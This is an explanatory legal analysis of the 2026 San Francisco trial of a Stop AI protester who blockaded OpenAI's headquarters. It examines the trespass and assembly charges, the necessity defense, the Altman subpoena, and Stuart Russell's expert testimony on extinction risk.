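One can fairly object that this makes two crimes out of one, since two people who trespass together also commit unlawful assembly, even if they disturb the public no more than one trespasser would. The Berkeley students similarly argued that section 407 should cover only breaches of the public peace, and Molinari rejected that argument. The objection is a good reason for the legislature to narrow the law, but it gave Kaufmyn's jury little basis for acquitting her. California also generally bars courts from punishing a person more than once for a single act, which limits the practical harm of the overlap.

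To be guilty, Kaufmyn also had to know that the assembly was unlawful. Stop AI had advertised a “legal protest”, which might protect someone who came for the speeches, but it offers much less protection to someone who sat in front of the chained door after Kirchner had invited the crowd to join an act of civil disobedience. She might say she thought the blockade was lawful because she believed in the “right of necessity” that Reichstadter proclaimed. But courts seldom excuse mistakes about the law, and the police had told the group it was on private property.

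### Refusing to disperse

The District Attorney described the fourth offense as a refusal to disperse at a riot. A riot involves force, violence, or a threat of violence that people can carry out immediately, and no account of the blockade mentions any of these. But Section 409 also applies to unlawful assemblies, so the prosecution did not have to prove that there was a riot. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2686. Refusal to Disperse* (2025), a person who stays after the order can be guilty even if she took no part in the assembly.

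Officers can use any words that make it clear to a reasonable person that they are acting officially and ordering people to leave the area, but they must give the order in a way that ensures people hear it.

It is debatable whether the police at OpenAI ordered the protesters to disperse. At Sproul Hall, the chancellor and a police captain went from floor to floor announcing that anyone who stayed would be guilty of unlawful assembly. The offer of the sidewalk at OpenAI, as the San Francisco District Attorney described it, was much milder. Dispersing a crowd usually means breaking it up, and these officers were willing to let the crowd stay together. The defense could argue that the police had proposed a new location, not ordered anyone to disperse.

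The prosecution could reasonably answer that the area people had to leave was OpenAI's property, and Kaufmyn did not leave it. The officers may also have given a blunter order that the District Attorney left out of a short press release. If the jury heard only the order as worded in that release, the wording was probably the defense's best argument on the charge.

### Speech on the sidewalk and at the door

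The First Amendment prevents the government from abridging freedom of speech and peaceful assembly. Sidewalks usually belong to the public, and people have long used them for political argument. The government can make reasonable rules about the time, place and manner of a protest there, but it can't clear the sidewalk because officials dislike the message. The First Amendment doesn't oblige private owners to host protests, so OpenAI could ask people to leave its property for almost any reason, and the police could enforce its request.

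This is why the offer of the sidewalk matters so much to the case. The deputy in *Wallace* objected to the leafleters' speech, telling them they could come back to the fair if they left their signs and leaflets behind. The officers at OpenAI let the protesters keep their signs and speeches and objected only to where they were sitting.

Ball, the man with the table at Disneyland, argued that the issue in his case was whether the park could ban all political activity on its land. Kaufman replied that the issue was whether the state could punish people for entering private property to obstruct a business, and that it plainly could. He quoted the US Supreme Court's rejection of the idea that protesters may spread their views “whenever and however and wherever they please”. He also noted that nobody had proved interference with the owner's business in the earlier California cases that favored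 speakers on private property.

California's constitution protects speech more broadly than the First Amendment does. *Robins v. Pruneyard Shopping Center* (1979) arose after a guard told high school students collecting signatures at a mall in Campbell, near San Jose, to leave. The state supreme court held that the California constitution protects speech and petitioning in privately owned shopping centers, when exercised reasonably. It reasoned that large malls had taken over much of downtown's role as a place where people meet and talk. The US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1980.

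The California court has since kept the rule within narrow bounds. In *Golden Gateway Center v. Golden Gateway Tenants Association* (2001), it refused to extend the rule to a San Francisco apartment complex that was not freely open to the public. In *Ralphs Grocery Co. v. United Food and Commercial Workers Union Local 8* (2012), it held that the area just outside a supermarket's entrance is not a public forum, even within a shopping center, because shoppers walk through it and do not stop there to socialize. (State labor laws separately protected the union pickets in that case.)

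If the strip in front of a supermarket falls outside the *Pruneyard* rule, the doorstep of an office building almost certainly does too. The protesters would have had trouble even at a mall, because the rule covers only the reasonable exercise of speech, and chaining the entrance is hard to call reasonable.

The chain can express an opinion about OpenAI, and Stop AI certainly wanted people to notice it. But it also keeps the door from opening, and the state may punish people for that whatever opinion they hold. The court drew a similar line for noise in *Brown*, holding that California could not punish people for shouting just because it disturbed others, even on purpose, but could punish shouting used as a cover for disrupting lawful activities. Kirchner's speech through the bullhorn was different from the chain, because the protesters could have repeated every word of it on the sidewalk.

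### The dismissed count

After the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, Judge Begert dismissed the business-interference charge. Gazetteer SF quoted Kaufmyn's lawyer, Mishaan, as saying this was "because of first amendment issues". The dismissed charge must be the one under section 602.1(a), since the newspaper listed trespassing separately. No other account of the ruling has been published. Neither the judge nor the prosecutors have explained it publicly, and it is unclear what kind of motion led to it. California judges who dismiss a charge "in furtherance of justice" must state their reasons in court, so if Begert used that power, a transcript may contain his reasons.

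Begert cannot have thought that the Constitution protected the whole blockade, because he would then have had to throw out the other three convictions too. The most likely explanation is that only section 602.1 has a written exemption for protected activity. Begert may have decided that the exemption covered some of what Kaufmyn did, or that the jurors had not received proper instructions about it. A person can violate section 602.1(a) by "intimidating" people as well as by obstructing them, so jurors could in principle have convicted her for chants and speeches. In *Brown*, the court threw out convictions for disturbing the peace because the instructions had left jurors free to convict people for expressing their views. Begert may have seen a similar problem, but this is a guess.

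The charge also posed a difficulty for prosecutors. Section 602.1(a) could apply only if OpenAI's headquarters was open to the public, but Kaufmyn then had a somewhat better claim to speak there under *Pruneyard*, whereas her claim was very weak if the premises were closed to the public. The other three charges didn't pose this difficulty.

The dismissal left Kaufmyn with convictions for trespass, unlawful assembly and refusal to disperse. The jury's finding that she had interfered with OpenAI's business still stands, because the trespass conviction under section 602(k) requires it. The trespass conviction also supports the other two. The assembly was unlawful only if the protesters had gathered to commit a crime, and Kaufmyn had a legal duty to disperse under section 409 only if the assembly was unlawful. If a higher court decided that nobody could have interfered with OpenAI's business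 on a Saturday, the prosecutors would have to identify another crime that the group had gathered to commit, or risk losing all three convictions.

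## The necessity defense, element by element

Kaufmyn went to trial to argue necessity, though she could also dispute whether anyone can obstruct a closed office. A defendant who pleads necessity accepts that she committed the crime and asks the jury to excuse her because she was preventing something worse. The classic case is a starving man who steals food. Kaufmyn wanted jurors to excuse her blockade in the same way, because she was trying to stop the race to build superintelligence.

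California's Penal Code does not mention necessity. Judges developed the defense, largely from *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), in which an appeals court ruled that a prisoner could tell a jury she had escaped to avoid an imminent sexual attack by other inmates. Judges have kept the defense narrow because it excuses people whose guilt the prosecution has already proved.

### What the defendant has to prove

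Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, Kaufmyn would have had to prove all of the following:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. When she acted, she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
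5. A reasonable person would have believed the same in those circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant has to prove necessity, but only by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that each element is more likely true than not. The prosecution must prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

This does not mean that Kaufmyn had to show that AI would probably kill everyone. A hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard can claim necessity without showing that he would probably have frozen. In *People v. Pena* (1983), a man drove drunk to follow a police officer who had searched his girlfriend and was driving her home, because he feared for her safety. A Los Angeles court held that he was entitled to a jury instruction on necessity. He had to prove that he acted on a real and reasonable fear, but not that the officer would have hurt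 her.

Jurors can consider necessity only if the judge instructs them on it. The defense usually begins with an offer of proof, a summary of what its witnesses would say. The judge is supposed to assume that this evidence is true, and must give a requested instruction if a reasonable jury could then find every element more likely than not. The judge can refuse if the evidence falls short on any one of the six elements. Federal judges in California apply much the same test, according to the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*.

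### Duress, self-defense and jury nullification

Duress covers people who commit a crime because somebody threatens them with immediate harm if they refuse. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats*, the threat must come with a direct or implied demand to commit the crime. Nobody threatened Kaufmyn to make her trespass, so David Krueger's image of AI companies holding a gun to everyone's head does not describe duress in her case. Unlike necessity, duress also negates part of the crime, since a person in immediate danger has no time to form a criminal intent.

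Self-defense would have given Kaufmyn an easier burden. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3470. Right to Self-Defense or Defense of Another (Non-Homicide)*, a defendant needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to doubt her guilt. Reichstadter used the language of self-defense at the doors when he told the crowd, "We have a right to protect our own lives." But self-defense excuses reasonable force against someone about to cause injury. Nobody at OpenAI was about to attack the protesters, and chaining an office door is not a way to fend off an attacker.

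Jury nullification, which is not a legal defense, happens when jurors believe that the prosecution has proved its case and that no defense applies, but acquit anyway because they think a conviction would be unjust. They can do this because an acquittal is final and jurors cannot be punished for their verdict. California judges do not tell jurors about this power, and they instruct them to follow the law even if they disagree with it. In *People v. Williams* (2001), the state supreme court upheld a judge's decision to remove a juror who refused to apply a law he thought was wrong.

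When a judge instructs the jury on necessity, jurors can acquit by following the law rather than setting it aside through nullification. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which they did, because the jury gives no reasons and the same testimony about human extinction might move jurors to do either. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to oppose the instruction and the evidence that comes with it.

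### Whether the danger was an emergency

In November 2025, nine months after the blockade, Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. A harm that far away does not look like an emergency. Her best reply is that an emergency depends on when people can still act, which may be long before the harm arrives. If engineers learn that a dam will collapse in a year unless repairs begin today, they already face an emergency. Stop AI believes that nobody could turn off a superintelligence once it existed, so the last chance to prevent the disaster would come while everything still seemed normal. Reichstadter made a version of this point to KQED when he said that the companies were pushing people toward a cliff and “no one knows how close that edge is”.

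This reading has some legal support. The standard instruction requires an “emergency” but does not use the word “imminent”. An appeal court noted in *People v. Patrick* (1981) that some versions of the defense treat the closeness of the danger as one factor in deciding whether the defendant's belief was reasonable. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), a court held that a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park was entitled to a necessity instruction, although his need for somewhere to sleep was neither sudden nor unusual.

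The prosecution's answer relies on *People v. Hsiung* (2026), which the California Court of Appeal issued on April 30, a month before Kaufmyn's trial. In 2018, Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights network Direct Action Everywhere, led several hundred activists onto a Sonoma County egg farm, where they entered barns and removed hens they believed were suffering. The next year he advised activists who entered a duck farm. A jury convicted him of conspiracy and two counts of trespass after the trial judge refused to let him plead necessity.

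Presiding Justice Teri Jackson agreed with the trial judge that the necessity defense was unavailable. She held that California law requires an imminent danger, and she used a dictionary definition of "emergency" as an unforeseen set of circumstances that calls for immediate action. Hsiung and his colleagues had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian, trained volunteers and timed both actions around an animal rights conference. Jackson concluded that people who had prepared so thoroughly were not responding to an emergency.

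Stop AI's preparations were simpler but just as damaging to the defense. The group had announced the sit-down in advance, and it had already blockaded OpenAI in 2024. People could still have acted after Saturday, February 22, since Kaufmyn's estimate left at least a year. Hsiung could at least point to animals that were suffering when he arrived, but the harm Kaufmyn feared had not begun. From jail, she told Democracy Now! that AI systems would “eventually” take control.

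Jackson's reasoning about planning is not entirely convincing. A mountain rescue team that studies the map before setting out is still responding to an emergency. Christopher Berry, a lawyer who supported Hsiung's appeal, told Roemer that ongoing cruelty is still an emergency (*Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, 2026). Planning matters mostly because it shows that people had time to try something else. But published Court of Appeal decisions bind trial judges throughout California, so a San Francisco judge in June 2026 had to apply the decision whether or not he found it persuasive. This element alone gave him good grounds to refuse the instruction.

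### Voting, lobbying and picketing

Two decisions from the 1980s involved protesters who also feared the end of the world. In *People v. Weber* (1984), the appellate department of the San Diego Superior Court reviewed two trials of people who had blocked streets or trespassed outside the weapons maker General Dynamics and a Navy submarine base. One trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on necessity, and the other had given the instruction. Judge Milkes held that the instruction should have been refused in both trials, because the protesters faced no immediate danger and could have demonstrated lawfully, as people in big cities did almost every day.

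Milkes argued that if fear of nuclear war excused trespass, hunger would excuse looting markets and unemployment would excuse robbing banks. The comparison is a little unfair to the protesters, since a looter takes something for himself and they did not. It also fits poorly with *Eichorn*, decided 14 years later, in which a court took a homeless man's need for sleep seriously. But Milkes had a point, because many people sincerely believe that their cause is a matter of survival, and a court has no neutral way to choose which of them may break the law.

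The California Court of Appeal's *In re Weller* (1985) is closer to Kaufmyn's case. David Weller and others ignored a warning and went onto the property of Lockheed Missiles and Space to hand leaflets to arriving employees. They wanted to call Robert Aldridge, who had led a design group at Lockheed and worked on the Trident missile, to testify that the Trident made nuclear war imminent and that a war could also start by accident. Kaufmyn similarly relied on an expert, Stuart Russell, who had spent his career in the field he was warning about.

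Presiding Justice Clinton White thought the defense failed despite Aldridge's testimony, because it did not show that the protesters lacked a lawful alternative. The protesters said they had already tried leafleting and political campaigning without success. They relied on *Lovercamp*, which excused a prisoner from complaining to the authorities if her earlier complaints had been futile. White replied that a prison is not a democracy. Citizens can vote and protest, he held, and neither politics nor lawful protest is “an exhaustible remedy for an unwise policy decision”, so the protesters still had lawful alternatives even though their earlier campaigns had failed.

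On White's view, voting, lobbying and lawful picketing count as adequate alternatives even when they have not worked. This makes “adequate” mean something close to “available”, so almost nobody with a political aim can meet the requirement. Justice Scott, in a separate opinion that a second judge joined, went further and wrote that no defense, whatever it is called, covers people who trespass to protest government policy. White left open whether necessity was part of California law at all, and Scott urged the legislature to clear up the confusion.

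Kaufmyn's lawyers could have tried to distinguish *Weller* on two grounds. First, White was writing about national defense, which elected officials control, whereas private companies decide whether to build AGI, and voters have had no say in it. Second, politics may be too slow, and a remedy that arrives after the disaster is not adequate. Opponents of missiles who lose one election can try again at the next, but according to Stop AI, there may be no next election after superintelligence.

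The point about private companies is weaker than it looks, because Lockheed was also a private company and Stop AI was asking the government to shut OpenAI down. After Kaufmyn's conviction, the group moved to City Hall, and Gazetteer SF reported her explanation that the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies." The jurors never heard this statement, since she made it after the trial, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that trespass was the only option.

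The argument about speed is better, and the judges who decided *Weber* and *Weller* did not really answer it, though they could have. They refused the defense even though nuclear war would also have put an end to elections.

The police offer of the sidewalk weakened the defense because it gave the protesters a lawful alternative a few feet away. To show that this alternative was inadequate, Kaufmyn had to name something the chain could achieve that a sidewalk protest could not. Reichstadter's answer was attention, and he credited the blockades with making news around the world. That may well be true, but wanting more publicity than a lawful protest would bring does not show that Kaufmyn had no alternative.

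The absence of any law against building AGI both helps and hurts Kaufmyn's defense. In *Hsiung*, Jackson doubted that the activists had run out of lawful options, because California lets anyone who suspects animal cruelty swear a complaint before a magistrate, who must then issue a warrant, and there was no evidence that Hsiung had done so. Kaufmyn could not have sworn a complaint about superintelligence, because building it was not a crime, and this helps her show that she lacked a remedy. But the absence of a law also suggests that lawmakers had not judged the danger as she did, and courts are reluctant to use necessity to overrule them. Courts refused the defense to a woman who hoarded dozens of cats to save them from being put down, because state law allowed the killing, and to a protester at an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right. These cases do not help Kaufmyn,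 but they do not settle the matter against her either, because the legislature had not expressly approved AGI.

### Weighing a trespass against extinction

The remaining comparison of dangers was much easier for Kaufmyn. If the choice is between a chained door and the death of every human being, the chained door is plainly the lesser evil. Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at a community college, also did nothing substantial to create the emergency.

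The prosecution could reply that a chained exit is a fire hazard, though no published account shows who was inside or what other exits they had. It could also argue from the wording of the instruction, which compares the danger the defendant created with the danger she *avoided*. If the blockade did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, she avoided no danger, and even a small fire hazard would be the greater danger.

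It is tempting to answer with expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a human life is worth $13 million, close to the figure that US regulators use when they assess safety rules. The loss of 8.2 billion people then comes to about $107 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Suppose also that the blockade cost everyone else $10,000. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

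$10,000 ÷ $107,000,000,000,000,000,

or about one in eleven trillion. Almost anyone who takes the risk seriously might think that a protest could do that much.

Courts have good reasons not to decide cases this way. Nobody can measure a change of one in eleven trillion, or even tell whether it is an increase or a decrease. A blockade might slow OpenAI down, but it might also discredit the people trying to regulate AI. If the second effect is slightly larger, the same enormous number counts against the protesters.

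The calculation would also excuse far too much. By the same arithmetic, destroying a billion-dollar data center would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one part in 107 million. Someone who believes that advanced AI will cure cancer could add up the lives lost to delay and conclude that she ought to chain the doors of Stop AI's meetings, and a jury that accepted the method from Kaufmyn would have to accept it from that person too.

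The calculation also ignores lawful protest. It compares the blockade with doing nothing, but the protesters could have protested lawfully on the sidewalk there at the same time. Only the *additional* reduction in risk from blocking the door can justify blocking it, and that reduction is much smaller and even more uncertain. Jurors have to consider this because the defense requires that the defendant had no lawful alternative.

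Judges consider how likely and how serious a harm is, so a small chance of death can justify breaking into a cabin when the same chance of catching a cold probably can't. But a defendant has to prove every element separately, so an enormous harm cannot make up for the lack of an emergency or a failure to try alternatives. The other requirements stay the same even when the feared harm is extinction, which can seem perverse, but relaxing them as the harm grew would give whoever made the most extreme prediction the most freedom to break the law.

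### Kaufmyn's belief and what the chain could do

Few people would doubt that Kaufmyn sincerely feared extinction, since she risked a year in jail over it. But the instruction also requires that she believed blocking the door was necessary to prevent the harm. A person can be certain that AI is dangerous and still think of a blockade as merely a useful way to get attention or recruit. Stop AI had described its blockades in roughly those terms, and the defendants told KQED that they were taking the charges to court to raise awareness. However, Kirchner told the crowd that the group would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI, and Kaufmyn later said that she and her co-defendants had decided to do “everything we can to stop this”. A jury could have found for her on this element.

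It is harder to say whether a reasonable person would have agreed. Under the instruction, jurors would have had to judge her belief by the circumstances when she acted, including what people knew in February 2025. By then, the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly compared the risk of extinction to the risk of nuclear war. Sam Altman had described the worst case as “lights out for all of us”, a remark that Kaufmyn quoted on the day her trial began. These statements were enough to make the fear itself reasonable, even though many experts disagreed. Jurors might have found it hard to ignore the progress of AI between the blockade and the trial, or the fact that everyone was still alive in June 2026, but neither could change whether her belief had been reasonable when she acted.

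The defense also requires that a reasonable person would have believed the chain would help. It blocked one entrance to OpenAI's headquarters for part of a Saturday, when the offices were closed. OpenAI's computers kept running, and its competitors kept operating.

The defense could reply that nobody expected a single blockade to stop AGI. Stop AI hoped that repeated blockades would draw in millions of people who would then force governments to act. If each step depended on the ones before it, the blockade was necessary even though it was not enough by itself. But the plan also depended on the free choices of many recruits, voters and legislators. In the cases where California courts have allowed the defense, the illegal act dealt with the danger directly. The prisoner in *Lovercamp* got away from her attackers by escaping, and the man in *Eichorn* met his need for sleep by sleeping in the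 park. Chaining OpenAI's door could prevent extinction only by persuading other people to act. Federal courts make a direct causal connection a separate requirement. California's instruction does not, but a defendant who lacks one will struggle to show that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary.

Kaufmyn's position on this point also conflicts with her best argument against the business charges, which is that the blockade interfered with nothing because OpenAI was closed. If so, it also did nothing to slow the development of AGI. Showing that it stopped more work would strengthen her necessity claim but also make her guilt on those charges clearer. Defendants may argue in the alternative, but these two arguments would have been awkward to make to the same jury.

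### An honest mistake about necessity

Hsiung lost on necessity but won on another issue. Before the egg farm action, Hadar Aviram, a criminal law professor, had advised him in writing that an activist who removed sick animals should be able to plead necessity successfully. A former federal prosecutor gave similar advice about the duck farm. The trial judge did not let the jury hear the parts of these opinions that dealt with necessity.

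Jackson held that this was an error. Trespass with intent to interfere with a business is a specific-intent crime, so the prosecution must prove a particular purpose as well as the act. In her view, a defendant who honestly but wrongly believes that necessity makes his conduct lawful may lack that intent, even if he knows that trespass is normally a crime. The California Court of Appeal therefore reversed his convictions on that charge and on conspiracy, but upheld his conviction for refusing to leave the property.

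Kaufmyn faced the same charge of trespass with intent to interfere, under section 602(k). A good motive does not ordinarily negate an intent to obstruct a business, but after *Hsiung* an honest belief that the obstruction was legal might. She could therefore have asked to present evidence of her beliefs to the jury even if the judge had ruled out the necessity defense, though no published account shows that she did.

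Her evidence of such a mistake was weaker than Hsiung's. He carried Aviram's opinion onto the farm, while no report mentions that Kaufmyn had any legal advice. She could point to Reichstadter's announcement of a “right of necessity” and to the group's plan, dating from 2024, to plead necessity in court. But Kirchner had called the blockade civil disobedience, which normally means breaking the law on purpose. Believing that an act is right also doesn't count as a mistake of law unless the person believes it is legal.

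The state attorney general's office complained that Jackson had blurred this distinction. It asked the state supreme court to strip the decision of its force as precedent, arguing that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" and that a defendant could use his own moral code to escape a crime of specific intent. This exaggerates the ruling somewhat, since the defendant must hold a good-faith belief about the law. But jurors may find it hard to separate a legal belief from a moral one when a defendant says that she had a right to act. Roemer reported in July 2026 that both sides had asked the supreme court to review the case.

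### Whether Judge Begert gave the instruction

The public record does not show whether the jurors in Kaufmyn's trial could consider necessity. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue it, but the judge had not yet ruled on it when the trial was about to start. Neither the San Francisco District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF reported how he ruled.

Several facts seem at first to answer the question:

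| Fact | Why it is inconclusive |
|---|---|
| Russell testified for the defense | Begert could have admitted his testimony to show Kaufmyn's good faith, or heard it and then refused the instruction |
| The trial took no more than nine calendar days | Kaufmyn guessed ten days with the defense and fewer without it. Nine calendar days is close to ten, but they included at most seven court days |
| ynet reported that jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law | The article relied on earlier American and British reports and may simply have inferred this from the verdict |
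| The prosecutor thanked jurors for following “the governing law” | He could have said this whether or not the law they received included necessity |

Russell's testimony is the best evidence that Begert allowed the necessity defense, because an AI researcher could add little about who blocked the entrance. It is weaker evidence than it would have been a few months earlier, because *Hsiung* created another basis for admitting evidence about a defendant's beliefs.

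The precedents favored refusing the necessity instruction. Under *Hsiung* and *Weller*, Begert could have held that a planned protest was not an emergency and that Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives. But a trial judge has practical reasons to give a doubtful instruction, because doing so removes one ground for appeal if the jury convicts, and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. In *Weber*, Milkes held that one of the trial judges should not have given the instruction, yet the convictions in that trial stood. We therefore cannot safely infer from the precedents that Begert refused it.

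If the judge instructed the jury on necessity, the guilty verdict means that all twelve jurors rejected the defense, though they did not have to agree on why. One might have thought the danger too distant and another that the protesters should have moved to the sidewalk, and both might still have believed all of Russell's testimony. The verdict would not be a finding that AI is safe or that Kaufmyn's fear was foolish.

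If the judge refused to let the jurors consider necessity, they had to decide only whether the prosecution had proved the four charges, and an acquittal based on the danger of AI would have been nullification. The verdict would then show nothing about what they thought of extinction risk. Stop AI had predicted that this would be the first trial in history where ordinary jurors were asked about that threat, but the judge would never have asked them. Kaufmyn's disappointment in humans would also be misplaced, because the jurors would have been following the judge's instructions.

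The jury in the first San Diego trial did not hear a necessity instruction and the jury in the second did, but both convicted. Milkes remarked that the defense might matter less than the protesters supposed. Two trials with different defendants and evidence are too few to show that, but they are a reason not to assume that Begert's ruling, whatever it was, decided Kaufmyn's case.

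## Evidence about human extinction in a courtroom

Kaufmyn's defense sought testimony on the danger of AI from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years that developers could lose control of what they build. Russell testified, but there are no reports that Altman did.

### The subpoena to Sam Altman

On November 3, 2025, Altman was on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served him with a subpoena to testify at the Stop AI trial. The scene made national news. According to KQED, Reichstadter expected Altman to testify that he was “consciously endangering the existence of humanity”.

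Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. This made sense because the trial judge would also decide whether the jury could consider necessity, and Altman's testimony mattered mainly if it could. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, for reasons that are not public. When the court called Kaufmyn's case on June 1, 2026, she told Gazetteer SF that her legal team hoped to reissue the subpoena, and that it would be “more than appropriate” for Altman to testify if the judge allowed the necessity defense. No report mentions a second subpoena.

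Kaufmyn apparently wanted Altman to confirm under oath what he had already said in public. That day she quoted his remark that the worst case is “lights out for all of us”, which he made in a January 2023 interview with Connie Loizos, the editor of the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC. In the interview, Altman first described a best case so good that anyone who talks about it sounds crazy. He then gave the bad case, without a probability or a date, and added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse.

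He had been blunter in 2015, when he said that AI would “probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world”, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. But he added that people would build great companies in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how serious he was.

The defense did not need Altman in court to prove that he had said these things. The rule against hearsay generally stops lawyers from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true, so the defense could not have used a recording of the interview to prove that AI might kill everyone. But it could have used the recording to show why Kaufmyn was afraid, and why a reasonable person who had heard the head of OpenAI talk this way might be afraid too, since neither point depends on whether Altman was right.

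Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to call witnesses, but if a witness objects, the defense must plausibly explain how the testimony would help on an issue the jury must decide. Judges commonly quash a subpoena when the witness knows nothing about those issues, or when someone else can give the same evidence with much less trouble. In civil cases, California courts protect top executives from pretrial questioning unless they have unique personal knowledge of the dispute. That rule does not govern criminal trials, though Altman's lawyers may have borrowed its reasoning.

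These grounds fit Altman fairly well. No account places him at the building on February 22, and Russell could explain the danger. The defense could reply that a warning carries more weight from the man building the technology than from a critic. Altman might also have known things the public did not, such as unpublished safety test results. But Kaufmyn could not have relied on secret results when she sat in front of the door, and her lawyers could only guess what he would say about them. He might well have told the jurors that OpenAI took the risk seriously and that careful companies should build AGI before careless ones did. Unless the defense identified something specific that only Altman could supply, the decision to quash seems reasonable.

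Altman's position did not exempt him from all testimony. In May 2026, a few weeks before Kaufmyn's trial, he testified in a federal court in Oakland, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts. In that case, though, he was a defendant and had taken part in the events in dispute.

### Russell's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

In the Oakland lawsuit, Elon Musk accused Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. His lawyers hired Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, according to the Associated Press' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom large over Musk-OpenAI trial* (2026). A month before Kaufmyn's trial, a federal judge had to decide how much Russell could tell a jury about the same danger.

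OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell. Its lawyers called him a “prominent AI doomer” and described his views as speculative and alarmist. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the dispute, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement about extinction from AI. The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair. A company can believe that a risk is real and still argue that it is irrelevant to a particular lawsuit, but it is harder for OpenAI to justify calling Russell alarmist for a warning that its own chief executive also signed.

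On April 30, before the jurors entered the courtroom, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. “We all could die because of AI”, he told Judge Gonzalez Rogers, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She replied that Musk was building his own AI company despite these risks, and that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands either. She then barred Russell from testifying about extinction or catastrophe. “This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence”, she said, but added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial.

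Russell took the stand within a week. He told the jury about discrimination by algorithms, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments had led them into psychosis. He also described a race in which the first company to develop AGI would gain a large and growing lead. When he turned to risks to society as a whole, such as mass unemployment, OpenAI's lawyer objected that he was speculating, according to a live-blog entry from the trial, *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026).

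On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Russell to agree that he had not directly evaluated the company's corporate structure or its specific safety policies, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. They did not try to show that AI was safe. Their approach was effective because Musk had to prove that OpenAI broke its promises, which a general account of the dangers of AI could not do.

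The judge's order did not stop Musk from explaining why he had founded OpenAI, so the jurors still heard about extinction. He testified that AI could cure every disease and make everyone wealthy but “could also kill everyone”, which had worried him from the beginning. The jurors heard the claim from Musk, who has a rival company, rather than from the scientist who had studied it.

None of this affected the outcome. After deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

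### Why the same evidence could matter in one court and not the other

Evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact that matters to the case more or less likely. The Oakland jurors had to consider what OpenAI's founders had promised and whether they had kept those promises. The answers would be the same whether the risk of extinction was 50 percent or zero. Molo could argue that OpenAI's mission was about safety and that jurors could not understand it without understanding the danger. But to understand the mission, they needed to know only that the founders *believed* in the danger, and Musk could testify to that himself.

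A defendant who pleads necessity has to show that she was responding to a grave danger, so the jury has to evaluate that danger. If Judge Begert let the jurors consider this defense, it would have made little sense to stop Russell from talking about extinction, the harm Kaufmyn said she was trying to prevent. Otherwise, his testimony was much less relevant, even to her good faith, because an expert on AI cannot say much about what she believed about trespass law.

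Relevant testimony must also be reliable. California judges are supposed to keep out expert opinions that rest on speculation, so the prosecution could have made the same objection in San Francisco that OpenAI's lawyers made in Oakland. Gonzalez Rogers seems to have had some doubts about reliability too. She said that Russell could testify about the risks she had “found credible”, and when Molo insisted that extinction was a real risk, she replied that she believed he might believe it. Her ruling was mostly about relevance, but perhaps not entirely. It did not bind Begert, a state court judge applying different law.

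### What Kaufmyn's jury may have heard

Gazetteer SF reported that Russell testified for Kaufmyn, but no published account describes what he said, what limits the judge set, or how the prosecutor cross-examined him. Nor does any account mention an AI expert for the prosecution. The San Francisco District Attorney mentioned neither Russell nor extinction when announcing the verdict.

The best guide to what Russell might have said is his deposition (questioning under oath before trial) in Musk's case on December 2, 2025. PC Gamer published parts of the transcript in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. A lawyer asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell said this was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

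He argued instead that people should accept an extinction risk of no more than about 1 in 100 million per year, roughly the background risk from asteroids. The estimates he had heard from leading scientists and company heads were vastly higher, and nothing they said gave him reason to think the true risk was close to that limit. He concluded that making the systems more capable “doesn't seem like a sensible move” until people know how to make them safe.

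A rough calculation shows how wide the gap is. In December 2024, two months before the blockade, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. If we take the lower figure and spread the risk evenly over 30 years, the chance in any one year is

1 − 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035,

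or about one in 285. That is some 350,000 times Russell's limit. If Hinton had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still be more than 300 times too high.

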